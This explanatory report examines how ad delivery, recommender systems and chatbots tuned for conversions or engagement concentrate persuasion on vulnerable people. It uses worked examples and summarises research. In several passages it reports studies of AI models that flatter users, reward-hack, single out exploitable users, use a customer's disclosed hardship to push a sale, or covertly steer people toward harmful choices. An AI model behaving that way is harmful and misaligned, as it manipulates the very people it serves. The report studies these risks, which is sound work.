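# How persuasive AI systems distribute influence between more and less vulnerable people

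## What does it mean for an AI system to distribute influence unequally?

Online services use machine learning to pick which advertisement a person sees, which video comes next and how a chatbot words its reply. Companies mostly tune these systems to increase things they can count, such as purchases, clicks, time spent or approval. People differ in how easily a message sways them and in how much harm they suffer when it leads them to a bad choice. Such a system may therefore influence some groups far more than others, and the worry is that people who are poor, ill, isolated or young will be swayed more and harmed more.

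Suppose an online lender that sells short-term loans tells its advertising system to get as many sign-ups as the budget allows. The lender does not ask it to target people in debt, and the system has no record of who is in debt. In the first week, the messages go out fairly evenly. But people who have just missed a bill sign up more often, and they leave traces, such as searches about overdraft fees or browsing at two in the morning near the end of the month. These traces are a proxy, meaning data that stands in for a trait the system never received. The system sends more messages to users with similar traces because those users sign up, and two months later most of the messages go to people in debt.

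The lender is invented. The nearest real measurement is in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers bought advertisements on Facebook, specified the same audience for each and recorded who was shown them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi companies. The researchers also ran pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, and delivery still differed with the hidden image. This suggests that the platform's software had sorted the advertisements before any viewer reacted to them. The study shows that a platform can sort people in ways an advertiser never chose, but it measured only gender and race, so it does not establish whether platforms also sort by hardship.

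### What the systems optimise and how they learn

In ad delivery, the platform chooses which users, among those an advertiser allows, see an advertisement. Instagram says it uses a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the quality of the advertisement and an "estimated action rate", the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. That action is called a conversion, and it may be a purchase, a deposit or a sign-up. Each click or purchase then improves the next prediction. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models that process thousands of a user's past clicks, views and purchases and compress them into a summary, which a second model compares with each candidate advertisement. Together with other modelling changes, this raised conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. If a certain kind of history predicts loan sign-ups, the model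 can use it without anyone labelling the user as "in debt".

A recommender system ranks posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicted engagement, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how it ranks posts from friends, pages and groups. A lightweight model cuts the available posts to about 500, further models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system sorts them by score. Its inputs include how many seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often they watched a video for more than 30 seconds. Meta says the aim is to find what users consider valuable and relevant, but most of the predictions it lists concern behaviour, such as whether someone will scroll past, click or skip. A teenager who enjoys videos about dieting and one who cannot stop watching them may leave much the same record.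 Users can press "Show less" to lower the score of similar posts for a while, but this only helps those who want to use it.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a stage of training in which a chatbot writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to those signals, among other changes. The resulting version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes rather than the votes alone.

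In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would earn a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, then trained a chatbot partly on those predictions. In live tests, the version that gave the predictions the most weight earned 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. Pushing the training too far produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users leave a Love reaction on only about 0.1% of messages, and the reactions cluster in areas such as emotional bonding with the chatbot. A small and probably unrepresentative share of conversations can therefore shape the replies that everyone gets.

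Ad delivery and recommender systems can concentrate influence by choosing who sees what. But a chatbot answers whoever writes to it, so any concentration of influence has to come from who uses it, how long they use it and what it tells them.

### Exposure, uplift and loss

Public argument about these systems tends to run three quantities together. Exposure is the number of persuasive messages a person receives. Uplift is the change in behaviour that a message causes, compared with what the same people would have done without it. The third is the loss per unit of uplift, which in the lender's case means the harm from each extra sign-up. For any group, they multiply:

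total loss = exposures × uplift per exposure × loss per unit of uplift

Uplift, the change in behavior that a message causes, is the measure people most often get wrong, because someone who buys after seeing a message might have bought anyway. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the four types of customer that marketers usually distinguish. "Sure things" buy with or without the message, and "lost causes" don't buy either way. "Do-not-disturbs" buy only if left alone, and "persuadables" buy only if they get the message. A system that ranks people by their predicted chance of signing up, as the estimated action rate does, may spend much of its budget on sure things. People in debt could then receive most of a lender's messages without the messages changing their behavior much.

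People who seem least likely to act are not necessarily the easiest to influence. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment with over 53,000 college students that tested reminders to renew financial aid. Targeting the students who looked least likely to renew harmed the results, while targeting those in the middle worked best.

Here is the lender again, with invented figures for 1,000 users and 1,000 messages.

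| | In debt | Not in debt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 200 | 800 |
| Messages received | 600 | 400 |
| Extra sign-ups per 100 messages | 5 | 2.5 |
| Extra sign-ups | 30 | 10 |
| Loss per extra sign-up | £200 | £50 |
| Total loss | £6,000 | £500 |

The exposure ratio is a group's share of all exposures divided by its share of the population, so that 1 means proportional.

- People in debt are 20% of users and receive 60% of the messages.
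- Their exposure ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3.

The burden ratio is a group's share of all losses divided by its share of the population.

- People in debt are 20% of users and bear £6,000 of the £6,500 lost, or about 92%.
- Their burden ratio is 92 ÷ 20 = 4.6.

People in debt make up 60% of those reached and 75% of those moved, and they bear 92% of the loss, so a critic and a defender of the lender could each quote a true figure. Spreading the messages evenly would not equalise the losses. If 200 messages went to people in debt and 800 to everyone else, the exposure ratio would fall to 1, but at the same rates of uplift and loss, people in debt would still bear two thirds of the total loss, a burden ratio of 3.3. Neither ratio measures scale, so a burden ratio of 4.6 could describe a total loss of £6,500 or £6.5 million.

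### Who counts as vulnerable

Vulnerability here means a lasting or temporary condition, such as poverty, illness, isolation, youth or addiction, that makes a person easier to influence against their interests or more badly harmed by such influence. Susceptibility is a narrower term for how much a given message changes a given person's belief or behaviour. A person can be high in one and low in the other. A rich gambler may be very susceptible but barely notice the losses, while a cautious pensioner may resist nearly every offer but be ruined by the one they accept.

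Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to identify vulnerable people. The older approach is to list groups. Article 5(3) of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive refers to consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Lists in research ethics are longer. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* names children, prisoners, people with mental disorders, elderly people, poor people and refugees. A list is practical because a regulator can often identify the people on it before anything goes wrong and then count them. But a list can leave out people who may be vulnerable. The directive's wording does not mention poverty, and legal scholars dispute whether its list is exhaustive, so it is unclear whether the lender's customers qualify.

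*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the complaint that labelling groups as vulnerable is both too narrow and too broad. Some labels treat vulnerability only as an inability to give informed consent, which overlooks people who understand an offer and are exploited anyway. Others cover nearly everyone, so nobody's particular needs stand out. Labels can also hurt the people they cover. Research ethics has often excluded children, pregnant women and elderly people from medical studies to protect them, so doctors know less about how to treat them.

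Situational accounts start from circumstances, such as a bereavement, a losing streak or a bad night, that can make almost anyone easy to exploit for a while. The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that each layer is a disposition to suffer harm in some context, and that a "trigger" turns the disposition into actual harm. This account covers a well-paid widower in the month after the funeral, whom no list of vulnerable groups would include, and it does not treat every eighty-year-old as helpless. Its drawback is that no register of such people exists. The legal blog Transformative Private Law describes attention to context as more nuanced but says it brings complexity and ambiguity into law. A condition that lasts one night may also be over before anyone outside the platform could detect it.

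Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, go further and argue that digital systems can make anyone vulnerable. Everyone has some bias, need or mood that could make a message work on them. The operators of apps and online shops collect data continuously, and they can change the service at any time and show each user a different version. Their constant experiments amount to an automated search for what works on each person, and the search improves the longer that person uses the service. One example in the paper is Pokémon Go, whose developer can adjust events and discounts based on players' recorded behaviour to get them to make more small purchases. On this view, vulnerability comes largely from digital markets rather than from consumers themselves.

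One objection, made on the Oxford Law Blogs, is that if everyone is vulnerable online then nobody is, and that children and people with addictions will always need protection as groups. Helberger and colleagues reply that a shared disposition does not mean equal risk, and that a technically skilled user is harder to mislead than a naive one. That seems right, but it brings back the comparison between groups, which any account of distribution needs because the exposure ratio of "everyone" is always exactly 1. Their argument does change which groups are worth measuring. These now include people who lost money at an online casino this week, as well as pensioners and people on low incomes.

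### Intended and emergent targeting

Targeting is intended when someone sets out to reach vulnerable people or to use their vulnerability. It is emergent when optimising for some other goal concentrates influence on them, as with the lender. Emergent targeting can also occur in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on simulated users' approval learned to single out exploitable users, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise reports misaligned behaviour in models that were trained to persuade but not instructed to misbehave.

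Real cases can fall between intended and unintended. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave customer-service chatbots a hidden sales goal and had the customer mention a hardship. In the plainest version, the instruction named only the option to sell, yet many of the models used the hardship to sell it. The business in that set-up intends the sale, but it is much less clear whether it intends the hardship to be used. Knowledge also matters, because a lender that reads its delivery reports in the third month and carries on can hardly call the pattern an accident. The distinction between intended and unintended makes no difference to the borrower's loss, but it matters for blame and for remedies, since removing an "in debt" option from the advertiser's menu would not change a system that never used one.

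Whether influence is unequal is a separate question from whether it is manipulative. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between arguing from the merits of the options and using a customer's disclosed vulnerability as a reason or a pressure to choose the one the business wants. In one of their scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Explaining to her that the refund is worth more is fair advice, but urging her to take the voucher because money is tight is exploitation. The lender's advertisement could influence people very unequally without any such exploitation, even if every word of it were true.

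Reaching vulnerable people can also do them good. If the system and its messages stayed the same but the product were free debt advice instead of a loan, an exposure ratio of 3 would be roughly what a charity hoped for. A health campaign also does good by finding the people most at risk, and the student-aid reminders were persuasion of this helpful kind. Helpful and harmful persuasion may use the same technique. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a wellbeing chatbot tuned on its users' behavior, and acknowledges that the same method would work for optimizing engagement alone. The chatbot's developers rewarded signs of therapeutic progress alongside retention, and were prepared to stop the experiment if distress or complaints rose.

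## When does maximising sales or engagement lead a system to vulnerable people?

A seller with a limited advertising budget has to choose who gets the next message. To earn the most, it should pick the person with the highest value of

(change in probability of conversion × revenue per conversion − cost of reaching the person) ÷ cost of reaching the person

The rule uses the change in probability, called the uplift, so it doesn't count a sale that would have happened anyway. Poverty, illness and loneliness matter only if they change the uplift, the revenue or the cost, and they can raise or lower each one. For example, a person in debt may be more likely to accept a loan but less likely to repay it.

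Ai, Chen and colleagues (2024), who work for a China Mobile subsidiary, state the same rule formally in *Improve ROI with Causal Learning and Conformal Prediction*. For each person i, let rᵢ be the extra revenue that a message causes and cᵢ the extra cost. Let zᵢ be 1 if the person gets the message and 0 if not. With a budget B, the firm's problem is to

maximise Σ zᵢrᵢ subject to Σ zᵢcᵢ ≤ B

Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but the firm can come close by sorting people by rᵢ ÷ cᵢ and working down the list until the money runs out. At worst, this forgoes about as much revenue as the most responsive person would have brought in. (Subtracting the cost first, as in the formula above, lowers every score by 1 and leaves the order unchanged.) In *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects*, Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues (2024), two of whom work at the travel company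 Booking.com, train a model to rank people directly by incremental profit. So some large companies are working on this rule, though much online advertising follows a cruder version.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller can reach 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom are vulnerable. All the figures are invented, and we assume for now that the message causes every conversion.

| | Vulnerable | Everyone else |
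|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Conversions per message | 4% | 1% |
| Revenue per conversion | £20 | £20 |
| Expected revenue per message | 80p | 20p |
| Cost per message | 5p | 10p |
| Net return per message | 75p | 10p |
| Net return per £1 spent | £15 | £1 |

The seller has £50, which buys 1,000 messages at 5p each, and sends them all to the vulnerable tenth. They produce 40 sales and a profit of £750. The exposure ratio is 10, the highest possible for a group of this size. If the seller picked people at random, £50 would buy only about 526 messages, because messages to other people cost more. Those would yield about seven sales and £87 of profit, almost nine tenths less.

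The lower price of reaching vulnerable people is part of the reason for this result, but not the main one. That price would have to rise from 5p to 40p before the two groups gave the same return per pound.

Unless something such as an exposure cap limits repeat messages, a seller with a bigger budget can spend the extra money on the same vulnerable people. With £950, the seller could send everyone one message and bring the exposure ratio down to 1. But a second or third message to vulnerable people produces more sales than a first message to anyone else, as long as more than 0.5% of those who receive the repeat convert.

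### How the pattern forms without a label

The example assumes that the system can tell the two groups apart. In practice, it has to learn to do this from their behaviour. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) explain how this works at Meta in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. The advertiser adds code to its website that reports each purchase to Meta. Meta trains a model on these reports to predict who else will buy, then shifts the remaining budget towards those people during the campaign. In the paper's illustration, an advertiser wants "likes" for a Facebook page and only women press the button, so the model directs the advertisement more towards women. The advertiser doesn't have to specify who its customers are, and may not know.

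Even a poor proxy can concentrate messages heavily on vulnerable people. Suppose the system can observe only late-night browsing, which 60% of the vulnerable people do and 10% of the others. That makes 600 vulnerable people and 900 others, so most late-night browsers are not vulnerable. But late-night browsers convert at 2.2%, against 1.1% for everyone else, and cost slightly less to reach, so the system spends the whole £50 on them. Vulnerable people then receive 40% of the messages, an exposure ratio of 4. Each further trace that separates the groups moves the ratio closer to 10.

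Privacy International's *Affiliate marketers find Facebook eases scamming* summarises a Bloomberg report in which marketers working on commission said that Facebook had "revolutionised scamming" by identifying "morons" for them to exploit. In their account, the seller supplies the offer and the platform finds the people who fall for it. This evidence is anecdotal, and the marketers had an interest in sounding clever.

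A feedback loop then strengthens this pattern. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which exposure shapes what users do, and their behaviour becomes training data that shapes the next round of exposure. In a simple version, the first round of messages goes out in proportion to the population, so vulnerable people receive 10% of them. In each later round, the system divides the messages between the groups in proportion to the sales each produced in the previous round. Because vulnerable people convert at four times the rate, each round multiplies the ratio of their messages to everyone else's by four. Their share rises from 10% to 31%, 64%, 88% and 97%. Real systems use more elaborate rules, but any rule that moves spending towards the sources of recent sales will also shift messages towards vulnerable people while the difference in conversion lasts.

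In a second loop, the message changes the person as well as the data. A loan may leave the borrower with less money next month and so more willing to take another, which raises the 4% itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a loop self-fulfilling when the system's decisions bring about more of what it predicted. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported a commercial example in November 2025. According to internal Meta documents, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to users' interests. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach to fraud.

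People can also react to a prediction in ways that prevent the predicted outcome, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls a "self-negating" loop. For example, a borrower who had a bad experience with one loan might ignore the next offer. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model this for recommender systems in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. They show mathematically that users who are aware of the influence and consume less can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the service. This protection depends on noticing the influence and being able to cut down, so it will do least for people who can't stop.

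A feedback loop may also cause a system to miss a vulnerable group. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only the items a system recommends receive feedback, so the system retrains on the results of its own earlier choices. Suppose the seller's system messages 25 vulnerable people before deciding whether to keep targeting the group. If each person has a 4% chance of buying, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. If the system then stopped messaging the group, it would never collect the data to correct its mistake.

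### Predicting conversions and predicting uplift

So far, we have assumed that the message caused every sale. Now suppose that most vulnerable buyers would have bought anyway, perhaps because they were already looking for the product. With the message, 4% of vulnerable people buy, but 3.8% would have bought without it, so the uplift is 0.2 percentage points. For everyone else, the rates are 1% and 0.2%, so the uplift is 0.8 points. On average, a message to a vulnerable person costs 5p and brings in 4p of extra revenue, a loss of 1p, while a message to anyone else costs 10p and brings in 16p, a gain of 6p.

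A system that maximises uplift sends 500 messages to people outside the vulnerable tenth, causes four extra sales and makes £30. A system that maximises conversions sends 1,000 messages to vulnerable people, causes two extra sales and loses £10. But the second system's report lists 40 sales, compared with only five in the first system's report. A seller who reads the reports will prefer the system that is losing money, and the vulnerable tenth will keep getting the messages.

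Much of the industry works from reports of this kind. Wernerfelt and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that Meta's purchase optimisation maximises incremental purchases. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), compares the standard industry count, which credits a sale to the last advertisement clicked within seven days, with the results of 2,226 randomised experiments on Meta. The count explained 19% of the variation between campaigns in incremental conversions per dollar, while the researchers' method, which learns from past experiments, explained 88%. The gap is smaller for practical decisions. Advertisers relying on the standard count would have made a different choice from the one based on the experiment in 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 8–12% using the new method. These figures compare campaigns rather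 than people, so they don't show which people a conversion-maximising system wrongly favours.

Predicted conversions are still some guide to uplift. Wernerfelt and colleagues, two of whom were Meta employees, ran experiments on more than 70,000 live campaigns. For each campaign, they optimised delivery for purchases in one slice of the audience and for clicks in another, and withheld the advertisement from a random tenth of each slice. The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 with purchase optimisation and would have been $49.93 with click optimisation. So advertisements move more of the people Meta expects to buy than of the people it expects to click.

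*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* got good results from a model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing their financial aid by the same factor. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If a message multiplies the odds by 1.5, someone with a 50% chance of acting rises to 60%, a gain of 10 points, while someone at 90% gains only 3 points. Someone at 4% gains 1.9 points, and someone at 1% gains 0.5. The students' baseline rates were near 40%, and those with middling chances of renewing responded most. Purchases from an advertisement usually happen at rates of a few per cent or less, so if the same assumption held, the likeliest buyers would also be the people the advertisement influenced most.

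*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) adds that estimates of uplift are often noisy. When effects are small and the features that predict conversion also predict the effect, a system that predicts conversions can choose its targets better than one that estimates uplift directly. Each product therefore needs its own experiments to establish whether vulnerable people are mostly easy to persuade or mostly going to buy anyway.

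Uplift targeting is now easy for advertisers to use. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* describes a setting they can turn on to aim for incremental conversions, using a system that Meta trained on thousands of past campaigns. In the example above, this setting would protect vulnerable people. But where vulnerability makes people easier to sway, it would direct more messages to them. Suppose both groups convert at 2% and cost the same to reach, and the message causes all the sales to vulnerable people but only half the sales to others. Maximising conversions would favour neither group, while maximising uplift would send every message to vulnerable people.

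### Why competition need not remove the profit from mistakes

An economist might object that if a seller profits from vulnerable customers' mistakes, a rival could win those customers by explaining the mistakes and offering a fairer deal.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why this can fail. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests overlook extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but end up spending $20 on them, so competition leads Hilton to advertise the room at $80. A rival called Transparent offers a room at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. The warned guests still book Hilton's $80 room, but now avoid the extras. Even counting the inconvenience, which they value at $10, their total is $90, less than Transparent's $100. The warning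 therefore benefits only the guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because teaching customers makes them less profitable for every firm, including the one that teaches them.

Hotels keep the charge hidden if the share of customers who overlook it is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself. Here, avoiding the $20 charge costs $10, so the share must be more than half. If six guests in ten overlook the charge, the competitive room price is $88. Those guests pay $108, while careful guests pay $98, including $10 of inconvenience. The hotel makes no profit because of competition, and the careless guests subsidise the careful ones.

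The result is weaker in Gabaix and Laibson's extension of the model, where customers face the charge repeatedly and eventually stop falling for it. If guests face the charge four times and fall for it three times, the threshold rises from half to two thirds. If they fall for it only once, the threshold rises above 100%, and the charge is no longer guaranteed to survive in the model. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new charges. If stress or illness slows learning, as seems plausible, vulnerable people would keep paying after others had stopped.

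Hilton in this model can't tell its guests apart. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what happens when a firm can. In its example, a bank's naive customers mistakenly overdraw by $2 more than they expect, for instance by mistiming a bill. If half the customers are naive and the bank has to treat everyone alike, it charges $1 per dollar overdrawn, because a higher fee would put too many people off useful overdrafts. If a monopoly bank can identify the naive customers, it raises their fee to $2 per dollar, which doubles their loss from $2 to $4, and drops the fee for the rest.

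In a perfectly competitive version of the market, when banks can identify naive customers, naive and careful customers are both worse off by 50 cents and banks still make no profit. Careful customers lose the subsidy that came from naive customers' mistakes, and naive customers face a higher fee that discourages overdrafts they would have valued. Banks compete on the prices that customers compare. A customer who doesn't expect to pay a fee doesn't compare it, so no bank gains by cutting it.

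These results depend on where the waste arises. When careful customers spend effort dodging a charge, identifying naive customers perfectly can raise total welfare, because firms stop imposing the charge on people who would only dodge it. A dealer selling useless extras to customers already in the shop offers everyone the same extras and gains nothing from knowing who is naive. This may apply less to online advertising, where the seller pays to reach each person and so has good reason to find those who will accept.

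Naive consumers in these models are people who misjudge a future cost, and they are not all vulnerable, since well-off people do this too. But Heidhues and Kőszegi cite research finding that people with lower incomes or less education make more investment mistakes, so the two groups overlap. They report limited direct evidence that firms discriminate by naivety, and expect it mainly because firms have both the incentive and the data. Johnen (2015) adds that firms can learn who is naive from their own customers' histories, and that this knowledge softens competition between them. In his model, a policy that disclosed customer information to all firms would help consumers, so more privacy does not always protect them.

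Maximising engagement works similarly, with time in place of money. Suppose a video service tests a new autoplay feature on 10,000 users. The 1,000 who find it hard to stop watch 12 more minutes a day, while the other 9,000 find the feature annoying and watch one minute less. Total viewing rises by 3,000 minutes a day, so a company that judges the feature by watch time keeps it, even though nine in ten users watch less.

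The annoyed users may leave, though, and Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model that threat in *Addictive Platform Design*. In their model, harmful content keeps people on a platform longer, and rational users, unlike naive ones, take the harm into account when they choose a platform. A monopoly that would lose many rational users shows little harmful content, which also protects the naive users. When a rival enters, the rational users may move there, and the dominant platform then has no reason to limit harmful content for the naive users who stay. Users are worse off under competition than under monopoly if the share of rational users is intermediate and the dominant platform's advantage is large enough, but better off if the share is high.

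In this model, each platform shows the same share of harmful content to every user who joins it. Naive users are protected because they share the platform with people who would leave over harmful content, much as the bank's naive customers pay a lower fee when the bank can't single them out. A recommender system that ranks content separately for each person could remove that protection without anyone switching platform, by showing the harmful material only to users who stay for it.

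### What pushes the other way

Vulnerable people are often too poor to buy much. Suppose the product in the original example were one that most of them can't afford, so that only 0.2% of them buy it. A message to them would then bring in 4p and cost 5p, losing 1p. The system would spend its whole budget on everyone else, and the exposure ratio would fall from 10 to 0. This would protect vulnerable people from a bad product, but it would also shut them out of a good one. Poverty reduces their exposure less when a product is sold on credit or in small payments.

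Refunds, defaults and fines can have the same effect by reducing what the seller earns from each sale. Suppose the product is affordable again, but 80% of sales to vulnerable people later cost the seller £25 each. The expected charge is £20 per sale, which equals the revenue. The seller then loses an average of 5p on each message, the cost of sending it, so the system stops messaging the group.

A charge changes who receives the messages only if it is large enough. A charge of £20 on the same 80% of sales would take away four fifths of the seller's revenue from vulnerable customers, but the seller would still target them, because 11p earned on a 5p message is a better return than 10p earned on a 10p message. The seller would switch to less vulnerable customers only when the charge reached just under £22. A regulator that set the charge slightly too low would therefore see no change in who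 receives the messages, and might conclude that charges don't work.

The system also has to receive data on the cost of defaults. Code that records a purchase at the checkout can't record a default three months later. Unless the seller sends that information back, or sets the system to optimise for an event later than the sale, the system will keep finding people who buy and then can't pay.

Raising the price of messages is less reliable than charging for bad outcomes. According to the documents that Horwitz describes, Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only when its software is at least 95% certain, and makes less certain suspects pay more to win an advertising auction. Meta said that its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the policy appears to cut exposure overall, but it may not do so for the people most at risk. If the seller in the example had enough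 money to reach everyone once, doubling the price of every message would leave no profit on the other 9,000 people but still leave 70p on each vulnerable person. The seller would then send 1,000 messages instead of 10,000, all of them to vulnerable people.

Sellers who want repeat business have a further reason to target less vulnerable people if vulnerable customers buy once and leave while the others come back. Each less vulnerable customer they win then brings in more revenue with every repeat purchase. The two groups are equally worth targeting when less vulnerable customers buy eight times on average, and above that the budget moves to them. Wernerfelt and colleagues found that purchase-optimised advertisements brought in more long-term customers per dollar than click-optimised ones, measured six months later. They note that this could reflect a better match between products and people,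 but also follow-up advertising or habit. Optimising for retention therefore may not protect vulnerable people, since compulsive customers come back as well as satisfied ones. In gambling, a system that maximises lifetime revenue might favour the compulsive customers.

Exploiting customers damages a firm's reputation when they complain or leave. Gabaix and Laibson treat these reactions as a ceiling on how much a firm can charge a customer who has been caught out, so they limit the loss per person without removing the incentive. They will restrain a firm most when the customers it wants to keep can see the harm to others. If an isolated person loses money to a personalised offer that nobody else saw, other customers have little reason to leave.

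The table shows the rule's prediction for each condition. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the figures come from the worked example with its £50 budget.

| Condition | Concentration on vulnerable people | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| They bring in more per pound and the budget is scarce | Expected | £15 per £1 against £1; exposure ratio 10 |
| The system has only a weak proxy for vulnerability | Expected, but weaker | Exposure ratio 4 |
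| Repeat messages still work and nothing limits them | Expected even with a large budget | A repeat wins if more than 0.5% convert |
| Most of them would buy anyway and the system maximises conversions | Expected, with little effect on behaviour | 40 sales reported, 2 caused |
| The budget reaches everyone and each person gets one message | Absent | £950; exposure ratio 1 |
| The service must treat all users alike and many would leave | Weak or absent | Model of Banchio and colleagues |
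| They cannot afford the product | Reversed | −1p a message against +10p |
| Refunds, defaults or fines cancel the revenue and the system receives the data | Reversed | −5p against +10p |
| Most of them would buy anyway and the system maximises uplift | Reversed | −1p against +6p |
| Other customers return often and vulnerable ones do not | Reversed | Others buy more than eight times on average |

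## Are vulnerable people easier for AI to persuade?

In the last section's worked example, a message persuaded 4% of vulnerable people and 1% of everyone else to buy. Those rates were assumed, and they caused much of the concentration. Experiments on AI persuasion can help test that assumption. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the difference in outcomes between them and the other participants is the uplift. Chatbots in these experiments have swayed many kinds of people, and the few reported differences between kinds of people are mostly small or uncertain. But almost none of the experiments were designed to compare vulnerable people with others, and some excluded vulnerable people.

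### Political opinions

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977 across three experiments. UK adults rated how far they agreed with a political statement, chatted for two to ten turns with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36–42% of the original change.

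*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The chatbots moved opinion by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot increased the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised funds for the charity.

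The researchers also divided the people being persuaded by 14 demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 subgroups. The chatbots were more persuasive than the humans by a statistically significant margin in 45 of them. This result measures the chatbots' lead over human persuaders, so it doesn't show that all groups are equally susceptible. Suppose a chatbot moved one group by 14 points and a human moved it by 8, while a chatbot moved a second group by 24 points and a human moved it by 18. The chatbot's lead would be 6 points in both groups, although the second was far easier to persuade.

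The subgroup result is evidence against the idea that some groups respond more strongly to every persuader. If a group responded twice as strongly to all of them, the chatbots' lead would also double in that group, but only two of the 14 traits changed the lead significantly. One was the person's prior opinion, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The other was knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowing little about a policy does not make someone vulnerable, but people with a new diagnosis or a first debt often know little about it too.

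Other traits may have mattered so little partly because the chatbots made many plausible claims, which can persuade people without targeting their individual weaknesses. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

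### Steering people against their interests

People usually lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so these results may not apply when AI persuades them to take bad loans or follow harmful advice. Three studies are closer to those situations.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal related to public policy, finance or health. In the finance version, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to a model that favoured one of them, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on their decision. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The chatbot had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health, where the cards were already unusually persuasive. The researchers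 also instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these instructions raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but they often made no significant difference to what people believed or did.

The main results compare groups of people only by country, not by age, income or education. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit money or agree to a next step, even though their beliefs had strengthened less. These comparisons pool people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether participants in India responded more strongly to AI or were generally more willing to sign or donate. The researchers leave studying the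 exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, come closest to testing vulnerability itself. They gave 233 participants imaginary situations, such as choosing a weight-loss medicine or handling a quarrel with a close friend, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants had a chatbot that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option. In financial situations, about 60% of the time these participants switched to a harmful option, compared with 28% or 36% with a neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures). In emotional situations, the rates were about 42% and 13%. Giving the chatbot a list of proven psychological tactics did not make it more successful.

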